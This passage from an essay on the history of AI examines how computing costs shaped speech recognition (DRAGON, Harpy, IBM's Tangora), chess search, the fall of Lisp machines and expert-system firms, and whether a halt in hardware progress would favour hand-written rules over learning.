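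DRAGON's success owed little to learning. Baker gave every state the same default probability of repeating, 0.9, which corresponds to an average sound length of 100 milliseconds. He picked the sample sounds by hand from 50 training sentences. Most of the improvement probably came from searching all the possibilities before deciding on any word, and search, like learning, is a general method. The errors were often in numbers, because the grammar allowed any number below a billion and the program had only the sound to distinguish them. For example, it transcribed "steps of one hundred points" as "steps of four points".

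Both systems ran on a PDP-10 and ARPA paid for both, so neither access to computing nor funding can explain why one researcher wrote modules and another searched a network. DRAGON, the slower system, was inconvenient but usable. It needed about 3.3 hours of processor time for the 18 sentences of the speech-analysis task, which last 68 seconds in all.

### Harpy meets ARPA's targets

Computing time would have made it hard to expand DRAGON's vocabulary to 1,000 words. Baker found that processing took 20.9 + 0.067n seconds per second of speech, where n is the number of states. The 194-word task had 2,356 states. If states increase in proportion to vocabulary, 1,011 words would need about 12,300 states, and each second of speech would take 14 minutes to process.

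Another student, Bruce Lowerre, found a way around this by testing which design choices in the two earlier systems had mattered. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes the result. Harpy kept DRAGON's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving between states. At each step it discarded every path that scored well below the best one, a technique known as beam search. Lowerre also merged duplicate parts of the network. The program learned pronunciations and sample sounds semi-automatically from recordings.

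In September 1976 Harpy met ARPA's targets on a document-retrieval task with 1,011 words. It got the meaning wrong in 5% of cases and used about 28 million instructions per second of speech, less than a tenth of what ARPA allowed. Carnegie Mellon's other entry, Hearsay-II, again used separate modules. With the same grammar, it got 16% of sentences wrong and ran two to 20 times slower than Harpy.

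The general method was now faster and more accurate, on the computers of an ordinary AI laboratory. Harpy still contained a great deal of human knowledge, because people had written its grammar and its rules for how neighbouring words run together. Reddy later thought that Hearsay-I's organisation would have been good enough to meet the targets if the group had known as much about acoustics in 1972 as it did by 1976. He had worked on all these systems and had no obvious reason to favour any of them.

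### Why IBM wanted a problem that used a lot of computing

IBM started a speech group in 1972 for a commercial reason. Frederick Jelinek, who soon took charge of it, said in his 2009 award speech, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, that the company worried computers might become fast enough for every need and customers would stop buying better ones. By his account, somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, gives a slightly different motive, which is that IBM was losing business to minicomputers and wanted a new market for mainframes. Either way, IBM benefited from heavy use of computing, whereas a university would have had to pay for it.

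Jelinek came from Cornell, where he had spent ten years on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had written doctoral theses in the subject, so they thought of the noisy-channel formula at once. Only four of the group's early members knew anything about speech. Managers lent the group some linguists. One of them promised to "just make a little grammar" for the language model but never did, and the linguists later went back to their old department.

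Without a grammar, the group estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it. A run of three words is called a trigram, and the simplest estimate comes from counting:

P(mail | please send) = count of "please send mail" / count of "please send"

This needs a huge amount of text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has 125 billion possible trigrams, so even 100 million words of text can contain fewer than one in a thousand of them. If "please send mail" never occurs in the text, its estimated probability is zero and the program can never recognise it. The group solved this by mixing in the counts for pairs and single words. Suppose "mail" follows "send" 2% of the time and makes up 0.1% of all words, and the three weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The estimate becomes

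0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061

Haigh reports that IBM's largest supply of text for speech research came from legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. They contained 100 million machine-readable words, a hundred times as many as the Brown Corpus. Other laboratories could have afforded to store that much text, which would have fitted on about 13 reels of tape, but not to have it typed. One typist working full-time at 60 words a minute would have needed about 14 years. IBM had already paid for the typing as part of its legal defense.

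### From the mainframe to a personal computer

By 1984 the group had a system that could transcribe sentences drawn from a 5,000-word vocabulary. Haigh writes that a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence, which made the system hard to demonstrate. Jelinek remembers 1984 as the year the group kept its promise to managers to run close to real time, using several of IBM's array processors (machines for fast arithmetic on long lists of numbers). The group also published a paper in March 1985 with "real-time" in its title. The overnight runs therefore probably belong to an earlier stage, but they show how much computing the researchers could use for one experiment. If a night is ten hours and a sentence takes ten seconds to say, the program ran 3,600 times slower than speech, making it about 20 times slower than DRAGON at its slowest.

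A few years later the system, now called Tangora after a champion typist, ran on a personal computer. *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer*, by Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, describes an IBM PC AT with added signal processors that did most of the arithmetic. The 5,000-word version got 2.9% of words wrong and the 20,000-word version 5.4%, and both kept up with the speaker. Users first had to read aloud for 20 minutes so that the program could adapt to their voices, and they had to pause between words. All seven test speakers belonged to the research group, so they were probably better at dictating to the system than customers would have been.

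The language model was essential. In the researchers' example, "Twenty two people are too many to speak to", four words sound almost the same and only the neighbouring words indicate the spelling. They measured the task's difficulty by its perplexity, roughly the number of words the program has to choose between at each point. It was 160 for the smaller vocabulary. Jelinek puts the perplexity of ARPA's task at only 2, but his memory of that programme seems unreliable. He describes the task as questions about ships, whereas Reddy, writing at the time, described it as document retrieval. Jelinek also calls DRAGON clearly the best of ARPA's systems, although Harpy handled five times as many words with fewer errors.

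A laboratory with only the PC and its signal processors could have run Tangora but would have had trouble developing it. The group wrote and tested its programs on VM/CMS, an IBM mainframe system, before moving them to the PC. It also computed the language statistics beforehand and stored them on disk, where they took up 15 to 18 megabytes.

Like DRAGON, early versions of IBM's system contained some expert knowledge, in this case phonetic spellings of every word. In *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System*, Bahl, Brown and colleagues complained that such knowledge was "subjective, difficult to extract, and subject to error", much as critics of expert systems did. They replaced the phonetic spellings with units that a program had derived from recordings. For eight new speakers, the share of wrong words fell from 3.5% to 2.5%. This is better evidence for learning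 than DRAGON's victory over Hearsay-I, because the researchers compared learned and hand-written knowledge inside otherwise similar systems.

Jelinek's group at IBM never stopped believing that grammar should help, and he says they were "sure" that a grammatical model would beat their crude trigrams. In 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster to have people mark up the grammar of a large collection of sentences, so that a program could learn from examples rather than follow rules written by people. They wanted quantity more than quality, and preferred ordinary native speakers to linguists for the work.

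### Full-width search in chess

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that looks six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, would have to consider about 1.8 billion positions (35⁶). In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described two ways to limit the search. The program could examine every move to a fixed depth, called full-width search, or use chess knowledge to pick a few promising moves and examine only those. Shannon expected the selective method to play better, and so did most programmers for the next 20 years.

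A selective program that considers seven moves per position instead of 35 has to examine only 118,000 positions to look six moves ahead. But those seven must include the critical move every time, because a strong opponent can exploit a single oversight. If the program includes the critical move in 95% of positions, it follows a line of six critical moves to the end only 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time.

Alpha-beta pruning made the full-width method more practical without this risk. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that one of the opponent's replies to a second move wins a knight. It can reject the second move without checking the other 34 replies, because they cannot make the move any better. If the program tries the best moves first, the number of positions falls from 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, to about 2 × 35³, or 86,000. That is fewer than the selective program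 would examine without pruning, and the result is the same as if the program had examined all 1.8 billion.

Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack, written at MIT in the mid-1960s, was the best-known selective program. It ran on a PDP-6 and played about as well as an average club player. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University also began with a selective program, which won the early American computer championships. In 1973 they rewrote it to search every move. One of their main reasons was that the new version was simpler, with no fragile code for deciding which moves to ignore.

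At that point they were using their university's CDC 6400, a large but not exceptional computer. Extraordinary machines and special chess hardware came later, which Moravec, in *AI's Sudden Boil*, attributes to the prestige of the game. Control Data gave the Northwestern program time on a Cyber 176, one of the fastest computers in the world. Running on that machine, the program played David Levy, a Scottish master who had bet John McCarthy and Donald Michie in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the 1978 match but lost one game.

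The table gives approximate speeds and ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% against them. An American master is rated at least 2,200.

| Program | Year | Hardware | Positions per second | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.7 (Northwestern) | 1978 | Cyber 176 | 3,600 | 2,050 |
| Belle (Bell Laboratories) | 1983 | special circuits | 160,000 | 2,200 |
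| Hitech (Carnegie Mellon) | 1988 | special chips | 175,000 | 2,400 |
| Deep Thought (Carnegie Mellon) | 1989 | special chips | 700,000 | 2,550 |

From Chess 4.7 to Deep Thought, speed rose nearly 200-fold and the rating rose by 500 points, or about 65 points for each doubling of speed. Not all of the gain came from speed. Hitech examined hardly more positions than Belle but had a rating about 200 points higher. Its designer, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, had built much more chess knowledge into its evaluation of positions. In the 1970s Berliner had argued for programs that searched less and relied more on knowledge. He ended up combining the two approaches, relying mainly on full-width search.

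Chess programs that relied mainly on knowledge did not keep up. Around 1980, David Wilkins at Stanford wrote one called PARADISE, with about 200 production rules. It solved difficult tactical problems while examining very few positions, but it couldn't play a whole game. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, spent years on a program meant to imitate a master's thinking, but it never became a serious competitor.

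Chess isolates the effect of computing power better than speech does, because full-width search needs no collection of examples and no learning algorithm. But chess suits search unusually well. Its rules are exact, and a program can generate every legal move and recognise checkmate without error, whereas a program that diagnoses infections has no such list of moves.

### What IBM had besides mainframes

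IBM's researchers had more computing power than almost anyone else in the field, and they chose the method that used the most. But they also had the antitrust documents, and their leader, Jelinek, had never worked on AI. A group of linguists with the same mainframes might have used them to run larger grammars. According to IBM's *Speech recognition*, Jelinek told the company's magazine in 1987 that an aeroplane doesn't fly by flapping its wings. Haigh notes that IBM didn't call the work AI.

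Speech researchers also had the advantage of a published training method. Hidden Markov models, like layered neural networks, are hard to train because nobody can observe what their middle parts should be doing. Leonard Baum and his colleagues had published a solution by 1972. Their procedure uses the current model to estimate how often each hidden state was responsible for each sound in the recordings, resets the model's probabilities to match those estimates, and repeats. No round makes the recordings less likely under the model. Researchers could look up this procedure in the 1970s, when Werbos could not find a sponsor for backpropagation.

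Many experts still rejected the approach. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a review Reddy wrote with Baker and another colleague, linguists knew that a finite chain of states cannot represent English grammar, and AI researchers doubted that anything so simple could capture the higher levels of language. Reddy and his colleagues answer that the model needed only to approximate language, and that a designer who found that some earlier word mattered could add states to record it.

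Faster computers alone would not have overcome these doubts. Reddy's and Baker's figures imply that the PDP-10 ran at about 0.3 MIPS, so Newell's study group was planning in 1971 for a computer more than 300 times as fast. The group still recommended using many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from the raw sound to the meaning. Experiments were more persuasive, and by 1975 Newell was suggesting DRAGON as a benchmark that more complicated systems would have to beat on speed or accuracy to justify their complexity.

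## Lisp machines and what followed when ordinary computers became cheap

People who wrote rules by hand also wanted better computers. In the 1970s a group at MIT's AI laboratory designed its own, the Lisp machine, and two companies spun out of the laboratory sold it for $100,000 or more. Ordinary workstations overtook it in the late 1980s. Computing was no longer expensive after that, so the years that followed are a test of the claim that its cost had held back neural networks.

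### Why Lisp ran slowly

In Lisp, a variable can hold a number, a symbol, a list or any other type of value, and the type can change while the program runs. An ordinary processor can't tell a whole number from the address of a list, since both are patterns of bits. For each addition, a Lisp system on such a processor therefore runs extra instructions to check the types of both values, choose the right way to add them and make sure the result fits. C skips these checks. *The Lisp Machine* (Withington, 1991) gives the example of adding 2,147,483,647 to itself, for which C can return −2 while Lisp returns the correct sum.

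Lisp stores a list as a chain of nodes, each with two addresses, one for an item and one for the next node. A node fit exactly into the PDP-10's 36-bit word as two 18-bit addresses, but 18 bits can address only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 words, or about 1.2 megabytes. XCON already took up four-fifths of that space in 1980. Lisp programs also create nodes constantly and soon abandon most of them, so the system has to find the abandoned nodes and reuse their memory, which is called garbage collection.

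Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt had a prototype of the Lisp machine by 1974. *Symbolics, Inc*, a student history of the leading manufacturer by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports that the original design reserved four of the 32 bits in each word for a tag that recorded the type of the data in the other 28. A later model, the Symbolics 3675, checked the types in hardware while it carried out the instruction, so the check took almost no extra time (Ragharan and Galant, 1992, *Analysis of a Benchmark Suite to Evaluate Mixed Numeric and Symbolic Processing*). Tags also saved memory. If the next item in a list was in the next word, a tag could record that, so the machine didn't need to store the item's address, and the list (3 2 1) took three words instead of six.

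The Lisp machines had special instructions for garbage collection and a much larger address space than the PDP-10. They also had virtual memory, which keeps part of a program on disk until the processor needs it. Compiled programs were smaller as well. A short factorial program took 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on Knight's machine. Each Lisp machine served one person at a time, whereas PDP-10 users had to share theirs.

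Other laboratories wanted the machine as soon as they heard of it. Phillips reports that MIT built about 30 for itself and had requests from Xerox, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford by 1980. Around 1990, Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory (KSL) listed 34 Lisp machines from Texas Instruments and two from Symbolics among its equipment.

Symbolic AI was therefore also short of computing resources, mainly memory and quick responses for programmers. The Lisp machine was no great advance in raw speed. The Symbolics 3600 ran TAK, a small test program made up mostly of function calls, in 0.60 seconds, while a PDP-10 with the KL10 processor took about half a second. Each researcher now had the equivalent of a whole PDP-10, but a single program ran no faster, as expected from Moravec's flat line.

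Laboratories that could buy Lisp machines could also have afforded to train small neural networks. In the early 1980s, two or three Lisp machines cost as much as a complete VAX-11/780, which could have trained NETtalk in about three days. But the laboratories had other uses for the money, and until 1986 few of their researchers had heard of backpropagation.

### Symbolics against Sun

Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Symbolics both started in 1980. LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each. Phillips reports that by 1986 the Lisp machine market was worth $200 million a year, of which Symbolics had 58%, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%. Graylin and colleagues quote an industry newsletter that put the number of Lisp machines worldwide at about 7,000 in 1988 and included a nervous joke that there might be fewer experienced Lisp programmers than machines.

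People usually compared Lisp systems using a set of test programs from a Stanford study that ran from 1981 to 1984, described in Gabriel's *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems*. The times below, in seconds, come from *Gabriel Benchmarks*, a confidential table from about the end of 1987 by GigaMos Systems, which had bought what was left of LMI. The faster version of the 3600 had an extra unit for fetching instructions.

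| Program | Main work | Symbolics 3600 | 3600 with fetch unit | Sun-3/260 | Sun-4/260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAK | function calls | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| BOYER | proving a theorem | 11.99 | 9.40 | 6.58 | 3.40 |
| BROWSE | matching patterns in lists | 30.80 | 21.43 | 22.1 | 5.09 |
| TRAVERSE | following links between records | 49.95 | 35.34 | 25.24 | 6.51 |
| TRIANG | searching for solutions to a puzzle | 151.70 | 116.99 | 71.83 | 28.14 |
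| FFT | floating-point arithmetic | 4.75 | 3.87 | 69.46 | no figure |

The Sun-4 was about three to five times as fast as the better 3600. This comparison favors Sun, because its programs declared the type of every variable in advance, which let the compiler leave out most of the checks that slow Lisp down. Few programmers would have written all their code that way. The Sun-3 also did very badly on FFT. But even allowing for some exaggeration, the Sun-4 was faster, and it was a general-purpose computer that could run everything else a laboratory or company used. LeCun's group also trained its digit reader, a useful neural network, on a Sun-4.

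Software had closed part of the gap. Gabriel saw some Lisp systems become two to three times as fast overall during the four years of the study, as their developers compared results and made improvements. Gabriel favoured ordinary hardware and helped to found Lucid, a company that sold Lisp for it. But Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, also conceded that Lisp on conventional machines was "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes", in a post quoted in lemonodor's *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* (2007).

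Lisp machines also lost out on price. In 1988 a machine in the 3600 series cost from $36,000 to $125,000, while Graylin and colleagues give $14,000 for a Sun that ran Lisp well enough for development, though it was probably slower than the models in the table. Phillips reports that the price of a Symbolics machine had fallen from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, so it halved about every 3.3 years, while the amount of ordinary computing that a dollar bought doubled every 18 months. Symbolics' machines also got somewhat faster, but not by enough to make up the difference. Withington, who worked for the company, explains that its market was too small to pay for the newest chip technology, so its processors were always a few generations behind.

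LMI went bankrupt in April 1987. Symbolics' product income fell from $101.6 million in the 1986 financial year to $55.6 million in 1988, and growth in service income offset less than a third of the decline. Xerox left the market in 1989 and Texas Instruments in 1991. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. Withington insisted in 1991 that Lisp machines could still match the latest workstations at running Lisp, but they later fell behind. According to *Description of Benchmarks*, a Sun Ultra 1, a mid-1990s workstation, ran TAK about 65 times as fast as the Symbolics 3600.

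Lisp machine makers had other problems besides cheap workstations. Many customers had bought their machines with money from the American missile-defence programme, which then shrank. Symbolics also spent twice the industry average on research, built its own monitors and signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. Knight thought the company would probably have struggled even with good managers, because Sun was taking its market while government purchases fell.

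Senator compares this hardware with today's. In the 1980s, small manufacturers made specialised AI computers in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, and general-purpose workstations, which had far more customers, overtook them. Today's specialised chips for large language models come from some of the world's best-funded corporations, above all Nvidia, and are part of the wider computing infrastructure. If Withington was right about why Symbolics fell behind, ordinary processors are much less likely to overtake Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia sells enough to pay for the newest manufacturing technology.

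### Did cheap computers help the software companies?

If expensive hardware had been the main problem with expert systems, companies that sold them for ordinary computers should have prospered. Phillips's company histories provide a way to check this.

| Company | Move to ordinary computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | PC product in 1984; dropped Lisp for C from the end of 1985 | lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988 |
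| Gold Hill | sold Lisp for PCs from 1984 | shrank from 85 employees to about 10 by 1990 |
| Lucid | sold Lisp for Sun and other workstations | revenue peaked at $5 million; investors later closed it |
| Palladian | moved its financial adviser to Apollo workstations in 1987 | closed in 1989 |
| IntelliCorp | Sun version, then a PC version in 1988 | made its last profit in 1989 |
| Neuron Data | wrote its product in C for the Macintosh, 1986 | sold more than 10,000 licences and survived |

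Most of them failed or shrank anyway. Even Neuron Data's customers built "cool" applications but never put them to work, a former marketing director recalled. In 1986 forecasters expected sales of expert systems to grow from $74 million in 1985 to $800 million by 1990. Revenue for the whole AI industry in 1990 was only around $400 million.

Hardware prices hurt particular companies. Applied Expert Systems sold a program for financial planners, but customers balked at installing the special Xerox computer it required. Palladian's first product cost $95,000 and needed a Symbolics machine, and its founder later blamed its failure partly on staying with Lisp too long. Palladian's second product, a $136,000 planning program, sold poorly. Carnegie Group, another expert-system company, bought the program for $30,000 in 1987. It could not make the software work in its existing form, so it moved the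 program to the PC and cut the price to $4,000.

Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, compares expert systems with relational databases, which companies such as Oracle were selling in the same years. Both technologies began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, and both came to market through start-ups with close ties to universities. Databases became standard in large companies, but expert systems did not, mainly because few customers had people who could build and maintain them. Cheaper computers were available to both industries, so the price of computers can't explain why one thrived and the other collapsed.

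Some knowledge-based software did need cheaper computing. Sanjiv Sidhu, who had worked in Texas Instruments' AI laboratory, founded i2 Technologies in 1988 to sell software for planning factory production. He said that computers had previously lacked the power to work out how one change would affect a whole production process. The company's revenue reached $362 million in 1998. But i2 also sold a finished product for one industry, whereas most of the earlier companies had sold tools.

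### Business rules

Rule-based programs outlasted the companies that had promoted them. Haigh writes that software developers renamed the idea "business logic" in the 1990s, and that rules became central to network security. NASA had needed an expert-system shell that ran on PCs, so it wrote CLIPS, its own version of a commercial shell, and licensed it cheaply to industry. Former LMI employees founded Gensym to sell software for controlling industrial processes, and its annual revenue was $35 million by the late 1990s. Neuron Data renamed its product a business-rules engine, and *AI memories* reports that it ended up with Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company.

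Because these programs ran on ordinary computers, hand-written rules remained in use after computing became cheap. People used these programs where somebody already knew the rules and wanted the computer to follow them, as in deciding who qualifies for a loan.

### The 1990s as a test

By 1993 a dollar bought more than a thousand times as much arithmetic on a PC as it had on a VAX. This was the change imagined in the counterfactual about the 1970s, and it came after backpropagation had been published. If price had been the only obstacle, neural networks should have become the dominant approach within a few years.

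Neural networks gained ground in the 1990s. As a student at Manchester in 1994, Haigh helped to write a profile of the university's AI group. Two of its seven members worked on neural networks, which the group's professor counted among perhaps three "islands of success" in AI. From 1996, banks' cheque-reading machines used Bell Laboratories' neural networks to recognise digits. But the main AI textbook of the period, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gave neural networks only one of its 27 chapters. Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, describes them as marginal until the 2010s.

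The larger change was a turn to probability. Judea Pearl of the University of California published the central book in 1988. In his Bayesian networks, each fact has a probability that depends only on its direct causes. Suppose a car won't start if the battery is flat or the tank is empty, and each happens independently 10% of the time. The chance that at least one has happened is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If the car won't start, the probability of a flat battery is therefore 0.10 / 0.19, or 53%. If the driver then finds that the tank is empty, the probability of a flat battery drops back to 10%, because the empty tank fully explains the failure. Separate rules like Mycin's do not make this correction unless somebody writes a rule for it.

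The networks also made probability manageable. A complete table for 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million entries. If each fact depends directly on at most two others, 80 numbers are enough, which a person can supply and a 1970s computer could easily have stored. Pearl's advance was mathematical and depended little on cheap hardware. Falling prices mattered much more to the turn to statistics in language processing, which followed the speech researchers' example, because they made large collections of text practical to store and process. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written grammars in research.

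Haigh thinks the AI winter itself helped, because researchers who had lost faith in the old methods were more willing to try new ones. Robots modelled on insects and programs that imitated evolution also became popular in the 1990s. If Haigh is right, the changes after 1987 were partly a change of opinion, and opinion would have changed less if expert systems had kept making money.

### Why neural networks took until 2012

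The delay may have occurred because computing, though cheap by the standards of 1975, was still far too expensive for networks like AlexNet. The Gateway PC of 1993 would have needed about 6,200 years to train AlexNet. To do it in one year, a PC had to become 6,200 times as fast, which takes 12.6 doublings. PCs would reach that speed in 2005 or 2006 at one doubling a year, Moravec's rate for the late 1990s, or around the end of 2011 at one doubling every 18 months. Training in a week takes almost six more doublings, which moves the date to between 2011 and 2020, depending on the doubling rate. Graphics chips provided much of this extra speed early. On these figures, neural networks would be expected to succeed at general vision around 2012.

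The calculation assumes that nothing much smaller than AlexNet would have convinced people, which may be wrong. On the other reading, a lack of examples, badly chosen initial weights and units, and many researchers' low opinion of neural networks mattered more. Better initial weights and rectified units did not require faster computers, and ImageNet did not exist before the late 2000s. The history of speech recognition is also hard to explain by a shortage of computing alone. When Siri appeared on the iPhone in 2011, its speech recognition ran in Apple's data centres, and computing and recordings were both plentiful. Haigh says that it still used the same basic statistical approach as IBM's early systems. Apple may simply have preferred a method that it knew would work.

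Experiments could separate the two readings. Someone could train a large network on ImageNet with 2012 hardware but only the methods of 1990. If it came close to AlexNet, computing and data would have been enough without the later ideas. The opposite experiment would use every later method and all of ImageNet, but only as much computation as a good laboratory could buy in 1998. If that network beat the best rival vision programs of that year, computing was not the barrier. Repeating both experiments with fewer labelled images would show how much the results depended on the data.

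The closest evidence comes from handwritten digits. Longer training on the same images hardly helped Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network, while Schmidhuber's group succeeded in 2010 with far more computing and a large supply of distorted digits. Both results make sense if extra computing helps only when there are enough varied examples to train on. A computer could generate such examples for digits, but in 1998 it could not have generated photographs of thousands of kinds of object. The high cost of computing is therefore a good explanation for the lack of success in general vision before about 2005. In the last few years before 2012, the shortage of labelled pictures and researchers' doubts about whether to collect them probably mattered at least as much.

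## Would a halt in hardware progress bring hand-built rules back?

In a hardware stall, a future period when price-performance improves very slowly or not at all, computing would be plentiful. In 1980 it was scarce but quickly getting cheaper. The history of expert systems is therefore a guide to a stall only if the choice between rules and learning depends more on how fast prices are falling than on how high they are.

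Computing costs far less than it did in 1993. Suppose a company rents an Nvidia H100, an AI chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, for $3 an hour and gets 40% of that speed. Each operation then costs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ dollars, roughly a four-millionth of its cost on the Gateway PC of 1993. The arithmetic for training AlexNet costs about a dollar, compared with nearly $4 million on the Gateway. If prices froze tomorrow, training the digit reader or TD-Gammon would still cost a tiny fraction of a cent.

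The trend has slowed, however. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys for training language models grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate it doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 18 months in the 1980s.

### What exactly would stop?

Even if computing stopped getting cheaper, AI companies could use more of it by spending more. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, spending doubled, and cheaper chips accounted for only about a quarter of the growth, counted in doublings. But spending can't keep doubling forever. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was spending almost $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026,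 and the figure had been growing fourfold a year. Two more years at that pace would take it to about $640 billion.

A shortage of chip factories or electricity, or a law, could also stop total compute from growing. A company could then expand only by taking computing from another company or from its own customers.

Compute per project can stop growing even while hardware keeps improving. Moravec described this in the AI laboratories of the 1960s to 1980s, so the expert-system era resembles a halt in compute per project much more than a halt in hardware progress. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest deliberately creating a similar limit by capping the share of an AI company's computing that goes into research on more capable models, for example at 15%. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which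 AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

A formula used in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rough idea of the effect on research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts out using 64% of its computing for this kind of research. If it cut that share to 15% and kept the same labour, progress would slow to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52%, of its earlier rate. Labour in the formula includes work by AI systems, so the company could make up some of the loss by using more of them, although they also need computing to run.

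### Why a stall might favour rules

The case for a revival of hand-written rules starts from Sutton's concession that human knowledge is worth building in when computation is constant. In his account, such knowledge loses out when much more computation becomes available, which would never happen if hardware stopped improving.

A stall would also make hand-written knowledge a better investment. Suppose a rule base costs $1 million and saves its owner $300,000 a year after upkeep. If a cheaper learning program will replace it in three years, it saves only $900,000 and isn't worth building. If computing prices instead stay where they are and nothing replaces the rule base for ten years, it saves $3 million. A patient sponsor in 1980 could wait for cheaper machines, but in a stall waiting would gain nothing.

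This argument works only if the learning program depends on cheaper hardware to catch up. It could also catch up through better algorithms or better data.

### What would survive a stall

A halt in hardware progress would not remove three things that research groups lacked in 1970: a method for training layered networks, large collections of examples, and trained networks worth copying. Textbooks now teach backpropagation, the text of the Web is stored on disk, and anyone can download the weights of many trained models.

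Sutton has a second argument for general methods that does not rely on falling prices. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concludes that researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. People who tried to write down common sense for Cyc would have faced this complexity even if computers had never improved. So his concession about constant computation favours rules mainly where there is little enough knowledge for people to write down.

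The Chinese AI company DeepSeek offers some evidence of what researchers do today when short of computing power. American export controls limit its access to advanced chips, and its chief executive has said that the bans on shipments, not money, are its problem. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, point out that its V3 model needed 2.8 million chip-hours of training, while Meta's Llama 3.1, which did no better, needed 30.8 million hours on superior chips. DeepSeek saved computing by changing the design and training of its network, which still learned from data. The comparison is rough, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. But a company short of chips in the 2020s had a good alternative to writing rules, one that the laboratories of the 1970s mostly lacked.

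### The price of a given score

Learning methods have recently improved much faster than hardware. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at Epoch AI, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. Answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Within 18 months, it cost 0.04 cents.

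Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a given score fell six times as fast as the price of computing. Measured in doublings, that ratio implies computing prices fell about 1.5-fold a year. Without that decline, the cost of a given score would still have fallen more than eightfold a year.

That figure probably overstates how fast prices would keep falling if hardware stopped improving. Prices include profit margins, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Two years after a model first reaches a score, the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year. Estimates also depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. Many cheap models also learn partly from the outputs of larger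 models, which companies could build only because they had more computing power each year.

Studies of training give a more direct measure of algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less compute to reach the same capability. On this kind of measure, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, found gains of about sixfold a year, higher than the threefold of earlier work but broadly consistent with it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It compares the most efficient models that reached each level of capability, including those that only caught up with a rival. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers had used a huge amount of computing to make up for inefficient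 algorithms, so later models could easily look efficient by comparison.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that more efficient training can produce a more capable model with the same computing or less, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

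Progress has sped up at OpenAI too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict a fixed set of the company's own code after pretraining, before any further training. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. We can't tell from the errors alone how much of the speedup came from larger training runs.

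None of this happened during a halt in hardware progress. The size of a training run doesn't include the computing used in the experiments that led to it, and Anthropic's total spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at the time. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Do better algorithms need growing compute?

If better algorithms deliver most of their benefit only on ever larger training runs, a halt in the growth of total compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks with and without the main innovations and found that all the changes they tested combined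 to make training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7.

They then trained networks of several sizes. The most important change was from the LSTM, a design that reads a text one word at a time, to the transformer, which processes all the words in a passage together. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as a transformer to reach the same error in their smaller runs, and 29 times as much in larger ones. They extrapolated a ratio of about 77 for the training runs of 2017.

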